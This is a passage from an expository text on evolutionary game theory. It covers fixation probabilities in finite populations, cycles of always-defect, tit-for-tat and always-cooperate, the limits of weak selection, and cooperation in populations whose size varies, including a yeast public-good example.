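They proved that the long-run shares in the full process approach these values as mutation becomes rare, provided that the new chain has a unique long-run distribution. *Comment on "Imitation processes with small mutations"* (McAvoy, 2015) gave another proof and extended the theorem to more general imitation processes.

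Mutation rates can strongly affect which strategy is most common. In one of Fudenberg and Imhof's examples, a population of ten plays the first of three strategies 72 per cent of the time, the second 6 per cent and the third 22 per cent. If players of the second strategy mutate a hundred times less often, its share rises to 87 per cent. In a population of 50, the same change leaves its share below 1 per cent, because selection then outweighs the difference in mutation rates.

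A strategy that looks weak in the infinite model can also be the most common in the chain. Fudenberg and colleagues consider three languages, with payoffs that measure how well two speakers communicate. Speakers of the first language earn 10 with each other and 1 with everyone else. Speakers of the other two understand each other well but earn only 9 or 8 with speakers of their own language. Under the replicator equation, the first language has the smallest basin of attraction, 31 per cent of all starting mixtures, but in a large finite population with rare mutation it prevails almost all the time. The results differ because the basins depend on mixtures of all three languages, while only two are present during a takeover, and the first language is very hard to displace when everyone speaks it.

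### Cycles of cooperation and defection

Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, applied this approach to the strategies always-defect, tit-for-tat and always-cooperate in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Always-defect is the only strict equilibrium, meaning that the other strategies earn less against it than always-defect does. Tit-for-tat is not strict, because always-cooperate does equally well against it. Imhof and colleagues found that a finite population nevertheless cycles from always-defect to tit-for-tat to always-cooperate and back, and that it can spend almost all of its time at tit-for-tat.

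In the running example of ten rounds, always-cooperate earns 30 against itself and against tit-for-tat but 0 against always-defect, while always-defect earns 50 against always-cooperate. For N = 100 and w = 1, the table gives the probability that a single mutant takes over and the resulting share of time the population spends with each strategy if all mutations are equally likely.

| Residents | Always-defect mutant | Tit-for-tat mutant | Always-cooperate mutant | Residents' share of time |
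|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-defect | – | 0.042 | 0 | 19% |
| Tit-for-tat | about 10^(−20) | – | 0.01 | 80% |
| Always-cooperate | 0.41 | 0.01 | – | 2% |

Defectors practically never displace tit-for-tat directly. But in a population of N tit-for-tat players everybody cooperates, so an always-cooperate mutant is neutral and takes over with probability 1/N. Defectors then invade easily, since nobody retaliates. Once they have taken over, always-cooperate cannot return directly, so defectors remain until a tit-for-tat mutant takes over.

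The population spends most of its time with everyone playing tit-for-tat because that state is the hardest to leave. Always-defect is a strict equilibrium, so selection opposes a rare tit-for-tat mutant, but tit-for-tat can still spread by chance until it is common enough for selection to favour it.

Tit-for-tat's share of time is 4.3 times that of always-defect. This is close to Nρ_A, which is 4.2, because the population leaves always-defect when a tit-for-tat mutant takes over, with probability ρ_A, and leaves tit-for-tat when an always-cooperate mutant takes over by neutral drift, with probability 1/N. Which of the two strategies is more common therefore depends on whether ρ_A exceeds 1/N. Without always-cooperate, it would depend on whether ρ_A exceeds ρ_B, and tit-for-tat would hold the population practically all the time.

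If w stays at 1, tit-for-tat stops being the most common strategy when the population approaches 900, because Nρ_A then falls below 1. Fudenberg and Imhof (2008), in *Monotone imitation dynamics in large populations*, likewise found that a population playing the repeated game cooperates most of the time if it is neither too small nor too large.

Neutral mutants have the same effect in richer models. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* describes simulations in which a neutral mutant typically makes it possible for the resident strategy to collapse. It cites work by García and van Veelen in which such indirect invasions account for more than 80 per cent of transitions in populations above 500.

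The shares also depend on which mutations are likely. García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, replaced the usual assumption of equally likely mutations with other reasonable patterns and found less cooperation, both in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and in a group game with punishment. If defectors in the example above produced tit-for-tat mutants a tenth as often, tit-for-tat's share would fall from 80 to 30 per cent and always-defect's would rise to 70 per cent. This matters because a conditional strategy may well be less likely to arise by mutation than an unconditional one.

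With three strategies the mutation rate itself can change which is most abundant. Antal, Traulsen and colleagues (2008), in *Mutation–selection equilibrium in games with multiple strategies*, derived the condition for large populations under weak selection. Let a_ki be what strategy k earns against strategy i. Define L_k as the average of a_kk + a_ki − a_ik − a_ii over all strategies i, and H_k as the average payoff of k against all strategies minus the average of all entries in the payoff matrix. Strategy k is more abundant than strategy j if

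L_k + NuH_k > L_j + NuH_j,

where u is the probability that an offspring adopts a random strategy. L_k measures success in pairwise takeovers, which matter when mutation is rare. H_k measures success in an even mixture of all strategies, which frequent mutation maintains. With two strategies both reduce to a + b > c + d, so the mutation rate makes no difference to the verdict.

In the repeated game, the more abundant strategy can depend on the mutation rate. If the game lasts 20 rounds, tit-for-tat is more abundant than always-defect when there are fewer than two mutations per generation (Nu < 2) and less abundant when there are more. This is because frequent mutation keeps supplying unconditional cooperators, whom defectors exploit and tit-for-tat players do not. With ten rounds or fewer, always-defect is more abundant under weak selection at any positive mutation rate, so tit-for-tat's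 80 per cent share in the ten-round example depends on strong selection as well as rare mutation.

### Eight strategies instead of four

The chain over uniform populations makes it practical to study many strategies, and the choice of which strategies to include can change the result. Song, Ogbo and colleagues (2026), in *Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation*, reconsidered a model of cheap talk, non-binding communication that does not itself affect payoffs. Each player first either announces that it will cooperate or stays silent, and then plays a one-shot donation game. A strategy specifies whether to signal, how to respond to a signal and how to respond to silence. This gives eight possible strategies, of which an earlier model included only four. A reasoning cost is subtracted from the payoff of every strategy except two: signalling and always cooperating, and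 staying silent and always defecting.

Song and colleagues used the Fermi rule to calculate the takeover probability for each of the 56 ordered pairs of strategies in a well-mixed population, and found each strategy's long-run share. When selection is very weak, all eight strategies are about equally common. As selection strengthens, defectors take over most of the time, so cheap talk does little for cooperation here.

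The larger set does change which defectors are most common. In the four-strategy model, they signal cooperation and then defect. In the full model with a reasoning cost, they stay silent and defect. The payoffs suggest why. Among the original four strategies, defectors who signal can exploit players who cooperate only with signallers, while silent defectors gain nothing extra. The full set also includes players who cooperate only with the silent, so each kind of defector can exploit four of the eight strategies, and the silent kind avoids the reasoning cost.

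Song and colleagues found cycles that sustain cooperation in simulations on a lattice, where players interact only with neighbours. In one of these cycles, silent defectors give way to players who signal and cooperate only with other signallers. Unconditional cooperators replace those players, then lose to players who stay silent and cooperate only with the silent. Silent defectors then invade. The same eight strategies do not sustain cooperation in the well-mixed model, so the result depends on the lattice.

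### How rare must mutation be?

Studies often apply the chain to populations in which mutation is not extremely rare. In *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives*, Ogbo, Song and Han (2025) use it for eight strategies in a game about adopting technologies and say that the approximation remains valid beyond the strict limit of rare mutation. Its validity there depends on how long mixtures of strategies last, because the method assumes that each mutant strategy either dies out or takes over before the next mutant arrives.

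Wu, Gokhale and colleagues (2012), in *How small are small mutation rates?*, worked out the requirement for two strategies in the Fermi process. They compared the true long-run distribution with the one from the two-state chain and measured the error by the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two probabilities of each state. For selection of fixed strength in a large population, they found that:

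- in dominance, coordination and neutral games, a mutation rate below a constant times 1/(N ln N) is sufficient for a given accuracy;
- in coexistence games, the mutation rate must be below a quantity that shrinks like exp(−γN)/√N, where γ depends on the payoffs and the strength of selection.

The first bound matches the N ln N steps that a takeover lasts in dominance and coordination games. The second reflects the exponentially long time for which selection maintains a mixture of strategies. Meeting this second bound is necessary but may not be sufficient.

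For N = 100 under neutrality, keeping the error to 1 per cent requires a mutation rate of at most about 1 in 100,000 per step, or one mutant in a thousand generations. In the coexistence game with a = d = 1 and b = c = 2, the maximum rate at w = 0.1 is about a quarter of that. At w = 1 it is about 2.5 × 10^(−15), or one mutant in four trillion generations, which is too low for any real population to meet.

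When mutation is more frequent, the chain can be very inaccurate for such games. In the game with a = 1, b = 4, c = 3 and d = 1, ρ_A is so much larger than ρ_B at w = 1 and N = 100 that the population in the chain is all A practically all the time. But a mixture lasts hundreds of millions of generations, so the population is nearly always mixed unless the wait between mutants is much longer than that. A is still the more abundant strategy, as the comparison of ρ_A with ρ_B implies, but its lead is much smaller than the comparison suggests.

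Mutations need not be as rare when selection is weak. Wu and colleagues note that if wN stays moderate as N grows, a mutation rate of order 1/(N ln N) is low enough even for coexistence games. This supports using the approximation in the model of Ogbo and colleagues, where N = 100 and w = 0.1. In one of their two games, the players who never make commitments face a coexistence game with a stable mixture at 80 per cent high technology. Selection makes this mixture last only about exp(0.5), or 1.6, times as long, so it does not invalidate the approximation for that pair of strategies.

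For more than two strategies, Wu and colleagues only conjectured that the milder bound on the mutation rate is enough when no mixture of any of the strategies is stable. In the cycle of always-defect, tit-for-tat and always-cooperate, no two strategies form a coexistence game. The slowest takeover in the cycle is the neutral drift from tit-for-tat to always-cooperate, which takes about N generations in the Moran process when it succeeds. If a defector arises during this drift, there may already be enough unconditional cooperators for it to invade, so the calculated shares hold only if defecting mutants are rare on that timescale too.

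## Do the conditions survive strong selection and other rules of copying?

The condition a + 2b > c + 2d, under which selection favours a lone A player's takeover, assumes weak selection in a large population. The larger the population, the weaker selection must be for both assumptions to hold, because the effect of selection builds up over the stages of a takeover and a larger population has more stages.

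### How weak selection has to be

The derivation of the condition replaced the product q_1q_2⋯q_m with 1 − w(h_1 + … + h_m), which is accurate only if w times the sum in brackets is small. The sum contains up to N − 1 payoff differences, so it can be roughly N times as large as a typical one. Therefore wN must be small, not just w.

Taylor and colleagues give a coordination game in which weak and strong selection lead to different results, with a = 2.9, b = 1.8, c = 2.2 and d = 2. Its invasion barrier is x* = 2/9, which is below one third. Under weak selection, a lone A player is more likely to take over than a neutral mutant whenever the population size N is at least seven. But in the Moran process with fitness equal to payoff, this is true only when N is between 10 and 76. At N = 30, a lone A player is 16 per cent more likely to take over than a neutral mutant, whereas at N = 200 it is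 only 0.36 times as likely.

In the Fermi process, the result for a large population depends on w and N only through their product:

Nρ_A ≈ 1/∫ exp[wN(0.2x − 0.45x²)] dx, with x running from 0 to 1.

The table compares this value with the weak-selection formula, which gives 1 + 0.05wN for this game.

| wN | Nρ_A by the weak-selection formula | Nρ_A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 1.50 | 1.30 |
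| 30 | 2.50 | 1.22 |
| 46 | 3.30 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 6.00 | 0.42 |

The formula is accurate at wN = 1 and overestimates A's advantage at wN = 10. Above wN = 46, it incorrectly predicts whether selection favours A. Even at w = 0.01, selection is too strong for the one-third law to hold in this game once the population exceeds about 4,600.

Selection disfavours A when the population becomes large, for the same reason that it disfavoured tit-for-tat. Because d exceeds b, a larger population has more stages in which A earns less. While A is rare, each ratio q_i is close to a number q greater than 1. In the Moran process at w = 1, q is d/b, or 1.11. As the population grows, the denominator of ρ_A begins with a longer run of terms 1 + q + q² + …, whose sum grows without limit, so ρ_A goes to zero.

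Sample and Allen (2016), in *The limits of weak selection and large population size in evolutionary game theory*, prove that ρ_A goes to zero when d ≥ b. If d > b, ρ_A also falls below 1/N, because A earns less during a fixed share of all N stages and the terms grow exponentially over them. This second result is correct, but its published proof counts only the first ln N stages, which is too few unless d/b is above about 2.7.

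### Which limit comes first

Weak selection can be combined with a large population in two ways. One is to let w go to zero for each N and then let N grow, which keeps wN small. The other is to let N grow for each w and then let w go to zero, which makes wN very large. Sample and Allen worked out both cases for the Moran process. Their results, leaving aside cases where a condition holds with equality or b = d, are as follows.

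| | w to zero first | N to infinity first |
|---|---|---|
| ρ_A | 1/N + (w/6)(a + 2b − c − 2d) | w(b − d) if b > d and a + b > c + d, otherwise 0 |
| ρ_A > 1/N | a + 2b > c + 2d | b > d and a + b > c + d |
| ρ_A > ρ_B | a + b > c + d | a + b > c + d |

Even a constant advantage gives different fixation probabilities in the two limits. If A always has 1.01 times the fitness of B, a lone A player takes over with probability 0.1045 when N = 10, which is close to 1/N plus half the advantage of 0.01. When N = 10,000, the probability is 0.0099, close to the full advantage.

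In games, whether A passes the 1/N test can also change. If N goes to infinity first, a lone A player in a coordination game never passes, however low the barrier. In a coexistence game, A passes only if x* is above 1/2 instead of 1/3, because the strategy with the larger share of a long-lived mixture almost always takes over eventually.

When the two strategies are exactly balanced, neither is sure to win. For a = d = 1 and b = c = 2 at w = 1, Sample and Allen's formula gives a limiting ρ_A of 1/4, because a lone A player survives while rare with probability 1/2 and each strategy then has an even chance of winning. Their formula corrects an earlier one by Antal and Scheuring for balanced games.

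Comparing ρ_A with ρ_B gives the same condition in either order. The comparison depends on a single product of all the ratios, so no stage gains weight relative to another as wN grows. This makes it the more robust of the two tests, but it only ranks the strategies. In a coordination game in a large population, both probabilities may be so small that neither strategy would replace the other in any realistic time.

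### The same payoffs under different rules

When selection is not weak, whether it favours cooperation can depend on the copying rule. In the running example with N = 100 and w = 1, tit-for-tat takes over with probability 0.042 in the Moran process but only 0.0041 in the Fermi process, compared with a neutral value of 0.01. Much of this gap comes from how the two processes scale payoff differences. Defectors earn about 10, so a payoff difference of 1 changes relative fitness by about a tenth in the Moran process. At w = 0.1, the Fermi process gives 0.044, almost the same as the Moran process at w = 1. The strength of selection at a given w therefore depends on the copying rule and the scale of the payoffs.

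The Wright-Fisher process differs more deeply, because it replaces the whole population in each generation. Each of the N offspring independently inherits strategy A with probability

i f_i/(i f_i + (N − i)g_i),

so the next number of A players follows a binomial distribution. With one tit-for-tat player in a population of four at w = 1, this probability is 9/43. The next generation has no tit-for-tat players with probability 0.391, one with 0.414, two with 0.164, three with 0.029 and four with 0.002. Because the number of tit-for-tat players can jump from one to four in a single generation, this is not a birth-and-death chain. The equation for φ_i involves every state, so, as with three strategies, finding the fixation probability means solving a system of equations.

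For this population of four at w = 1, the Wright-Fisher process gives ρ_A = 0.235, below the neutral value of 0.25, while the Moran process gives 0.259, above it. With sufficiently weak selection, both processes favour tit-for-tat. The results differ at w = 1 partly because random drift per generation is half as strong in the Wright-Fisher process as in the Moran process, so the same w has about twice the effect relative to drift.

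The conclusion about which strategy selection favours is more robust when one strategy dominates. *Moran-type bounds for the fixation probability in a frequency-dependent Wright-Fisher model* (Chumley, Aydogmus and colleagues, 2016) uses an argument that holds at any intensity of selection and allows jumps of any size. If A earns more in every mixture, the expected number of A players always rises from one generation to the next. The final number is N with probability φ_i and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is Nφ_i. This must exceed the starting number i, so φ_i > i/N. Reversing the argument shows that defection in the one-shot donation game keeps its advantage under all such rules.

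Chumley and colleagues also bounded the fixation probability from above and below for large enough populations. Both bounds have the form of the Moran formula for a constant advantage, (1 − q^i)/(1 − q^N), with different constants q below 1. A lone dominant mutant's chance of taking over therefore does not shrink to zero as the population grows.

### How general the one-third law is

In the limit of weak selection, the one-third law holds for many processes. Pfaffelhuber and Vogt cite separate proofs for the Moran process, the Wright-Fisher process and a general class of models in which individuals are interchangeable. Lessard and Ladret (2007) gave the last of these proofs, showing that the law holds for any process in the domain of Kingman's coalescent, the standard model of family lines traced backwards in time. In this model, only two lines merge at a time, and every pair is equally likely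 to merge next.

These properties gave an opponent a one-in-three chance of being an A player when three lines were traced back. They hold in a large population if no parent produces a sizeable share of the next generation, as in Moran and Wright-Fisher populations. This condition can fail for animals such as Pacific oysters, in which a few parents may produce a large share of the offspring. Many family lines can then merge at once, and the theorem no longer applies.

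*Universality of weak selection* (2010) approaches the question from the copying rule. Suppose that an individual copies another with probability p(z), where z is w times the other's payoff advantage. For small w, the ratio of the step probabilities is

q_i ≈ 1 − w[2p′(0)/p(0)]h_i,

where p′(0) is the slope of p at equal payoffs. The rule therefore only multiplies w by a constant, which is 1 for the Fermi process. The one-third law follows if individuals sometimes copy an equally successful player and the slope at that point is not zero. In Moran processes, the slope of fitness as a function of payoff plays the same part. For imitation rules, the agreement extends to terms in w², provided that w is rescaled. For Moran processes it generally does not, because the second-order terms also depend on the curvature of the fitness function and on the payoff levels.

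The law can fail if the slope is zero. One example in the paper is the copying probability 1/(1 + exp(−z³)), which hardly responds to small payoff differences. The weak-selection calculation then contains h_i³ in place of h_i. For a large coordination game, this moves the threshold from x* < 1/3 to

x* < 0.377.

Large payoff differences count for more under this rule, and the largest ones in A's favour occur when A is common.

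The corresponding Moran process, in which fitness is 1 plus the cube of w times the payoff, has no fixed threshold for x* at all. In a large population under weak selection, the condition is

a³ + 2a²b + 3ab² + 4b³ > c³ + 2c²d + 3cd² + 4d³.

With a = 1.7, b = c = 0 and d = 1, the barrier is 0.37 and A meets the condition. Adding 1 to every payoff doesn't change the barrier, but A no longer meets the condition, because the left side is now 46.4 and the right side is 49.

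A third exception is a rule under which individuals never copy anyone who does worse or equally well. The population then moves only in the direction of selection, however small w is, so a lone player below the barrier has no chance of reaching fixation. The law holds only if people respond at least a little to small payoff differences and occasionally make mistakes. Both seem likely for human imitation, although a person who ignores differences below some threshold would not meet the first condition.

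### Rankings that change as selection strengthens

Theorists often use weak selection to rank strategies by how common they are in the long run. *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games* (2013) tests whether such a ranking holds under stronger selection. It assumes that mutation is rare, so the population moves between uniform states as single mutants take over.

Under an imitation rule, the ranking of two strategies can change when they play in groups of three, but not when they play in pairs. Under the Fermi rule, only the sum of the payoff differences matters, so changing w cannot reverse the ranking. The paper compares this with a rule of almost the same shape, based on the error function. Under that rule, the odds against copying a worse strategy grow roughly with the exponential of the squared payoff difference when differences are large. Suppose A's payoff differences in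 the three mixed states of a population of four are 2, 2 and −3. Their sum is positive, which favours A. But 3² is greater than 2² + 2², so strong selection under the error-function rule favours B.

With three strategies, changing the selection intensity can change how the strategies rank, even in pairwise games. The paper's numerical test drew each payoff at random, from either a normal distribution or a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. For every game, it calculated the strategies' long-run shares in the Fermi process over a wide range of selection intensities and counted how often two strategies swapped ranks. About a quarter of the three-strategy games had at least one swap. Swaps quickly became more common as the number of strategies grew, until they were almost certain.

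Checking both extremes of selection intensity does not show how strategies rank in between. For any smooth, strictly increasing copying rule and any chosen intensity, there are three-strategy games in sufficiently large populations whose strategies are equally common both without selection and in the strong-selection limit, but swap ranks at the chosen intensity.

Such changes affect cooperation in a public goods game that the paper cites. The game has cooperators, defectors and punishers, who contribute and also pay to fine defectors. Punishers are the most common under weak selection, but defectors overtake them under moderate selection. When always-cooperate was added to the running example, tit-for-tat's lead over always-defect also depended on strong selection.

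The figure of one quarter shows that changes in ranking are not confined to specially constructed games. It is a poor guide to how often a published ranking is wrong, because random payoffs are not a sample of the games that people or animals play. A weak-selection ranking of many strategies needs checking at the selection intensities of interest, which the chain over uniform populations makes easy.

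### What very strong selection leaves

For two strategies playing in pairs, very strong selection reduces the classification to three kinds of game. In the Fermi process, the terms in the denominator of ρ_A are exp[−w(h_1 + … + h_m)]. As w grows with N fixed, each term after the first either tends to zero or grows without limit, apart from exact ties.

| A lone mutant earns more than the residents if it uses | Strong-selection limit |
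|---|---|
| A but not B | ρ_A goes to 1 and ρ_B to 0 |
| neither strategy | both probabilities go to 0 |
| either strategy | one probability goes to 1 and the other to 0 |

The last row is the finite version of a coexistence game. If the sum of all h_i is positive, every partial sum is positive too, so all terms after the first vanish and A takes over. If the sum is negative, B takes over. The time to takeover still grows exponentially with w, so an observer would see a mixture of A and B.

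Under strong selection, two of the five scenarios for invasion and replacement disappear. The two strategies can no longer both have a fixation probability above the neutral value of 1/N, and a strategy that earns less than the residents as a lone mutant can no longer exceed it either. Tit-for-tat therefore loses the advantage that a finite population gave it. For N = 4 in the Fermi process, its fixation probability exceeds 1/N only up to about w = 0.35.

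The three remaining kinds of game correspond to dominance, coordination and coexistence in an infinite population, but the same payoffs can fall into different classes in finite and infinite populations. In the game with a = 3.1, b = 1.02, c = 3 and d = 1, A dominates in an infinite population, but strong selection makes B win when N = 20 and protects each strategy from invasion by the other when N = 25. Increasing the selection intensity w cannot remove these effects of a small population, because w does not change which strategy earns more.

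### When stability depends on the process

A strategy that is ESS_N resists both invasion and replacement. Whether it resists replacement depends on the whole path to takeover, so Molina and Earn show that a strategy can be stable under one process and not under another, no matter how large the population is. They consider any process without mutation in which the type with the higher average fitness is expected to increase, including processes in which the number of mutants changes by more than one at a time.

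Their example is again the snowdrift game, at a contribution level where small changes have no first-order effect on relative payoff. Whether a slightly different mutant does better then depends on the second derivatives of the benefit and cost functions. For pairs in a large population with a share x of mutants, the mutants earn more if

(1 + 2x) × (second derivative of benefit) > second derivative of cost.

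If the benefit's second derivative is positive, the outcome depends on the ratio of the cost's second derivative to the benefit's.

| Ratio | A lone mutant | Fixation of the mutant |
|---|---|---|
| below 1 | earns more | every process favours it |
| 1 to 5/3 | earns less | the Fermi process favours it, some others oppose it |
| 5/3 to 3 | earns less | the Fermi process opposes it, some others favour it |
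| above 3 | earns less | every process opposes it |

The disagreement can arise when the number of mutants changes in large jumps. Suppose that a lone mutant in a population of 100 leaves 50 descendants with probability 0.019 and none otherwise. The expected number is 0.95, so selection opposes the mutant while it is alone. If mutants do better when common and take over from 50 with probability 0.6, the lone mutant takes over with probability 0.0114, above the neutral 0.01. The jump skips most of the stages at which mutants would earn less, whereas a process that changes the number of mutants by one at a time has to pass through all of them.

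Infinite-population predictions are reliable in the last row, where mutants earn less in every mixture. In groups of size G, the corresponding ratio must exceed 2G − 1. The condition also holds if benefits show diminishing returns and costs accelerate, a common assumption about cooperation. The infinite model then correctly predicts a stable level of contribution in sufficiently large populations, although the level shifts slightly in a finite one. Outside these cases, a researcher needs to specify the process. Molina and Earn add that there is no general rule for how large the population must be, because that depends on both the game and the process.

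### What laboratory games can test

Experiments can examine the copying rule directly by recording whose payoffs people see and what they do next. *Universality of weak selection* cites an experiment by Traulsen, Semmann, Sommerfeld, Krambeck and Milinski (2010), which suggested that some aspects of weak selection appear in how people change strategies in behavioural games.

The one-third law depends on the copying curve's height and slope near equal payoffs. If the slope is clearly above zero, we can rule out the cubic rule and others like it for that setting, and twice the slope divided by the height gives an effective w on the scale of the Fermi process. Whether selection is weak also depends on the size of the group. An effective w of 0.05 would give wN = 1 in a group of 20 and wN = 100 in a population of 2,000. In the game with payoffs 2.9, 1.8, 2.2 and 2, the weak-selection formula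 is accurate for the group of 20 but has the wrong sign for the population of 2,000. The estimate of w also depends on the unit of payoff, so recording payoffs in cents instead of euros makes it a hundred times smaller. People may also respond differently when the stakes are actually raised.

People also try strategies at random, which acts as mutation. A person who switches to a less successful strategy may be exploring in this way or imitating by mistake. Exploration is clearest when someone switches to a strategy that nobody in view is using. Frequent exploration would undermine any prediction based on one mutant taking over before the next appears. In a group of 20, the bound on the exploration rate, of order 1/(N ln N), is about one random change in 60 decisions, up to a constant that depends on the accuracy required. For two strategies playing in pairs, the condition for A to be more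 abundant still holds under frequent exploration if people respond only to payoff differences and explore equally in both directions.

Measuring a fixation probability is much harder. An experimenter would need tens of thousands of groups of 100, each observed until one strategy had disappeared, to distinguish a probability of 0.012 from the neutral 0.01. Short experiments with small groups can therefore test the assumptions about copying, but predicting takeover in a large population from their results still depends on the model.

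## Can cooperation be favoured when the population's size itself changes?

In the running example, everyone earns 30 in a population of tit-for-tat players and 10 in a population of defectors, yet both populations have N members because the Moran process follows every birth with a death. In nature, cooperators may form a larger population, and chance has less influence on a larger population. A model with fixed N leaves out both effects.

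### Births and deaths that are not paired

If births and deaths are separate events, describing the population takes two numbers instead of one: the number of A players, i, and the number of B players, j. Each birth or death changes one of these by one, so the total, N = i + j, also changes. A reaches fixation when the last B player dies while some A players are still alive.

The neutral benchmark follows from a short calculation. Suppose that strategies have no effect on who reproduces or dies. The next newborn then uses A with probability i/N, so the expected share of A after a birth is

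(i + i/N)/(N + 1) = i/N,

which is the share before it. The same is true after a death. Since the expected share never changes, and the final share is either 1 or 0, A takes over with probability i/N, provided that the population does not die out first.

The benchmark for a single mutant therefore depends on the population it enters. Let N_A be the size of an all-cooperator population and N_B the size of an all-defector population. A neutral cooperator takes over a population of defectors with probability 1/N_B, and a neutral defector takes over a population of cooperators with probability 1/N_A. If cooperators raise the environment's carrying capacity, N_A is larger than N_B, so a neutral cooperator is more likely to take over than a neutral defector.

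### How much cost the size difference can offset

Houchmandzadeh and Vallade (2012), in *Selection for altruism through random drift in variable size populations*, built a chain of this kind. More cooperators make births more frequent, and more defectors make deaths more frequent. The population size stays between N_B and N_A. If cooperators disappear, births stop and the population shrinks to N_B, and if defectors disappear, deaths stop and it grows to N_A. Cooperators benefit everyone equally, but each is slightly more likely to die than a defector, with a relative disadvantage ε. In the deterministic version of the model, cooperators vanish whenever ε is positive.

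In the chain, a small cost lowers a cooperator's chance of takeover by about ε/2 and raises a defector's by the same amount, as in a Moran process with constant fitness:

ρ_A ≈ 1/N_B − ε/2 and ρ_B ≈ 1/N_A + ε/2.

The cooperator therefore has the higher fixation probability if

ε < 1/N_B − 1/N_A.

For N_B = 90 and N_A = 100, the cost must be below 0.0011. At a cost of 0.001, a single cooperator takes over with probability 0.0106 and a single defector with probability 0.0105. As with three strategies, the states form a grid, so Houchmandzadeh and Vallade solved the equations for all states numerically. Their solutions agreed very closely with the condition.

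### A public good with yeast-like numbers

Constable, Rogers and colleagues (2016) give a more detailed model in *Demographic noise can reverse the direction of deterministic selection*. Producers (the A players) release a substance that helps the whole population reproduce, as some yeast cells do when they release invertase, an enzyme that breaks down sucrose outside the cell. Non-producers (the B players) use the substance without making it. Crowding causes all deaths, and producing lowers a cell's baseline birth rate by a fraction ε.

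The analysis assumes that the size of the population adjusts much faster than its composition. The numbers of the two types then stay close to a line that runs from N_B non-producers at one end to N_A producers at the other. Chance moves the population along this line in both directions, while the cost pushes it towards the non-producers. If producers start with a share f, they take over with probability

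φ = [exp(εN_B f) − 1]/[exp(εN_B) − 1].

A single producer among non-producers starts at f = 1/N_B, and a single non-producer among producers starts at f = 1 − 1/N_A. Comparing the two probabilities of takeover gives ρ_A > ρ_B if

ε < ln(N_A/N_B)/N_B.

For the yeast-like case, Constable and colleagues use a cost of 0.06, measured in experiments, with N_B = 28 and N_A = 302. The condition holds for costs up to 0.085, so producers are the better invaders. Their formula gives a fixation probability of 0.014 for a single producer and 0.0068 for a single non-producer. They chose the habitat size, and therefore the population sizes, to illustrate the effect.

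The main limit on this mechanism is that the permitted cost is of order 1/N. With ten times as many cells of each type, it falls from 8.5 to 0.85 per cent. In a habitat that could support either a million non-producers or, at the same ratio as before, 10.8 million producers, it would be 2.4 parts in a million. A more productive public good helps only a little, because the permitted cost depends on the logarithm of the size ratio. Doubling N_A from 302 to 604 raises the permitted cost from 8.5 to 11 per cent. Constable and colleagues therefore expect non-producers to dominate well-mixed yeast cultures.

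### Favoured by which test?

Constable and colleagues describe the result as a reversal of selection, which they judge by comparing ρ_A with ρ_B. The other test used at fixed N gives a different answer.

| | Single producer | Single non-producer |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral value | 0.036 | 0.0033 |
| Fixation probability at a cost of 0.06 | 0.014 | 0.0068 |
| Ratio to the neutral value | 0.40 | 2.1 |

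At any positive cost, a single producer is less likely to fix than a neutral mutant would be, and a single non-producer is more likely to. The producer is still more likely to fix than the non-producer because it starts as one of 28 individuals, while the non-producer starts as one of 302.

Noise does push the number of producers upwards along the line, but if production has no cost, their expected share stays the same. In the yeast-like case, a population with equal numbers of each type has about 51 members. If the share of producers then rises by ten percentage points, the population grows and gains about 11 producers. If the share falls by ten points, the population shrinks and loses only about 8, so the expected number of producers rises. Constable and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage disappears if the population starts with equal numbers of both types. The two types are then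 equally likely to take over if production has no cost, and non-producers are more likely to do so if it has one.

Which type is more common in the long run depends on where newcomers come from. If single invaders of the missing type reach every population equally often, producers hold the population about 68 per cent of the time in the yeast-like case. But if invaders arise by mutation, at the same rate per individual, a population of 302 producers generates nearly eleven times as many mutants as a population of 28 non-producers, and the producers' share of time falls to 16 per cent. If production had no cost, their share would be exactly one half, because the larger population would resist each mutant better but also generate more of them, and the two effects would cancel out. Constable and colleagues mention that larger populations are more prone to mutation, but their model does not include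 it. The producers' advantage in a single well-mixed population is therefore convincing when invaders are occasional immigrants, but doubtful when they are mutants.

In simulations from *The role of the ecological scaffold in the origin and maintenance*, drift could establish altruists in a single population when nutrients were severely limited, but the altruistic population remained vulnerable to non-altruistic mutants.

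Other kinds of noise can raise a mutant's fixation probability above its neutral value. Constable and colleagues discuss an earlier model in which types grow equally fast when uncrowded but differ in how often they reproduce and die. In their version, a rare mutant with half the residents' birth rate, and a correspondingly lower death rate, takes over with about twice the neutral probability, which equals its starting share of the population. *The arrow of evolution when the offspring variance is large* (2022) finds that demographic noise can favour cooperation or defection even when both types have the same carrying capacity.

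### Games that determine the size of the population

In these models, a cooperator's relative cost is always the same. In *Stochastic evolutionary games in dynamic populations*, Huang, Hauert and Traulsen (2015) instead let a game determine the death rates. When two individuals compete, each may die at a rate inversely proportional to its payoff against the other. If r is the birth rate minus the death rate without competition and M sets the scale, a population of only A players fluctuates around aMr individuals and a population of only B players around dMr, so higher payoffs produce larger populations.

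One example is the snowdrift game, in which two people share a task and each would rather leave it to the other than do it alone. With a = 1, b = 0.5, c = 1.5, d = 0.05 and Mr = 1,000, a population of only cooperators numbers about 1,000 and a population of only defectors about 50. A mixed population settles at about 964 cooperators and 18 defectors, whereas the replicator equation for the same payoffs predicts only 47 per cent cooperators. The 18 defectors are much more likely to die out by chance than the 964 cooperators, and when they do, the population returns to full cooperation.

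Much of the difference from the replicator equation comes from using reciprocals of the payoffs. A payoff of 0.05 makes competition between two defectors twenty times as deadly as between two cooperators, which keeps defectors rare. The example shows that a game can shift the odds towards cooperators through population size, but the figure of 98 per cent cooperators depends on this particular rule.

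Fixation also no longer ends the process. After one type disappears, the other fluctuates around its own carrying capacity until it dies out too, so the only absorbing state is an empty habitat. The expected time to extinction grows rapidly with population size, and a population of cooperators usually lasts longer than one of defectors. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, however, defectors die less often in competition than cooperators do, whatever the mix of the two types. In the deterministic model they therefore displace the cooperators and leave a smaller population, which is more likely to die out.

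### Takeover while the population grows

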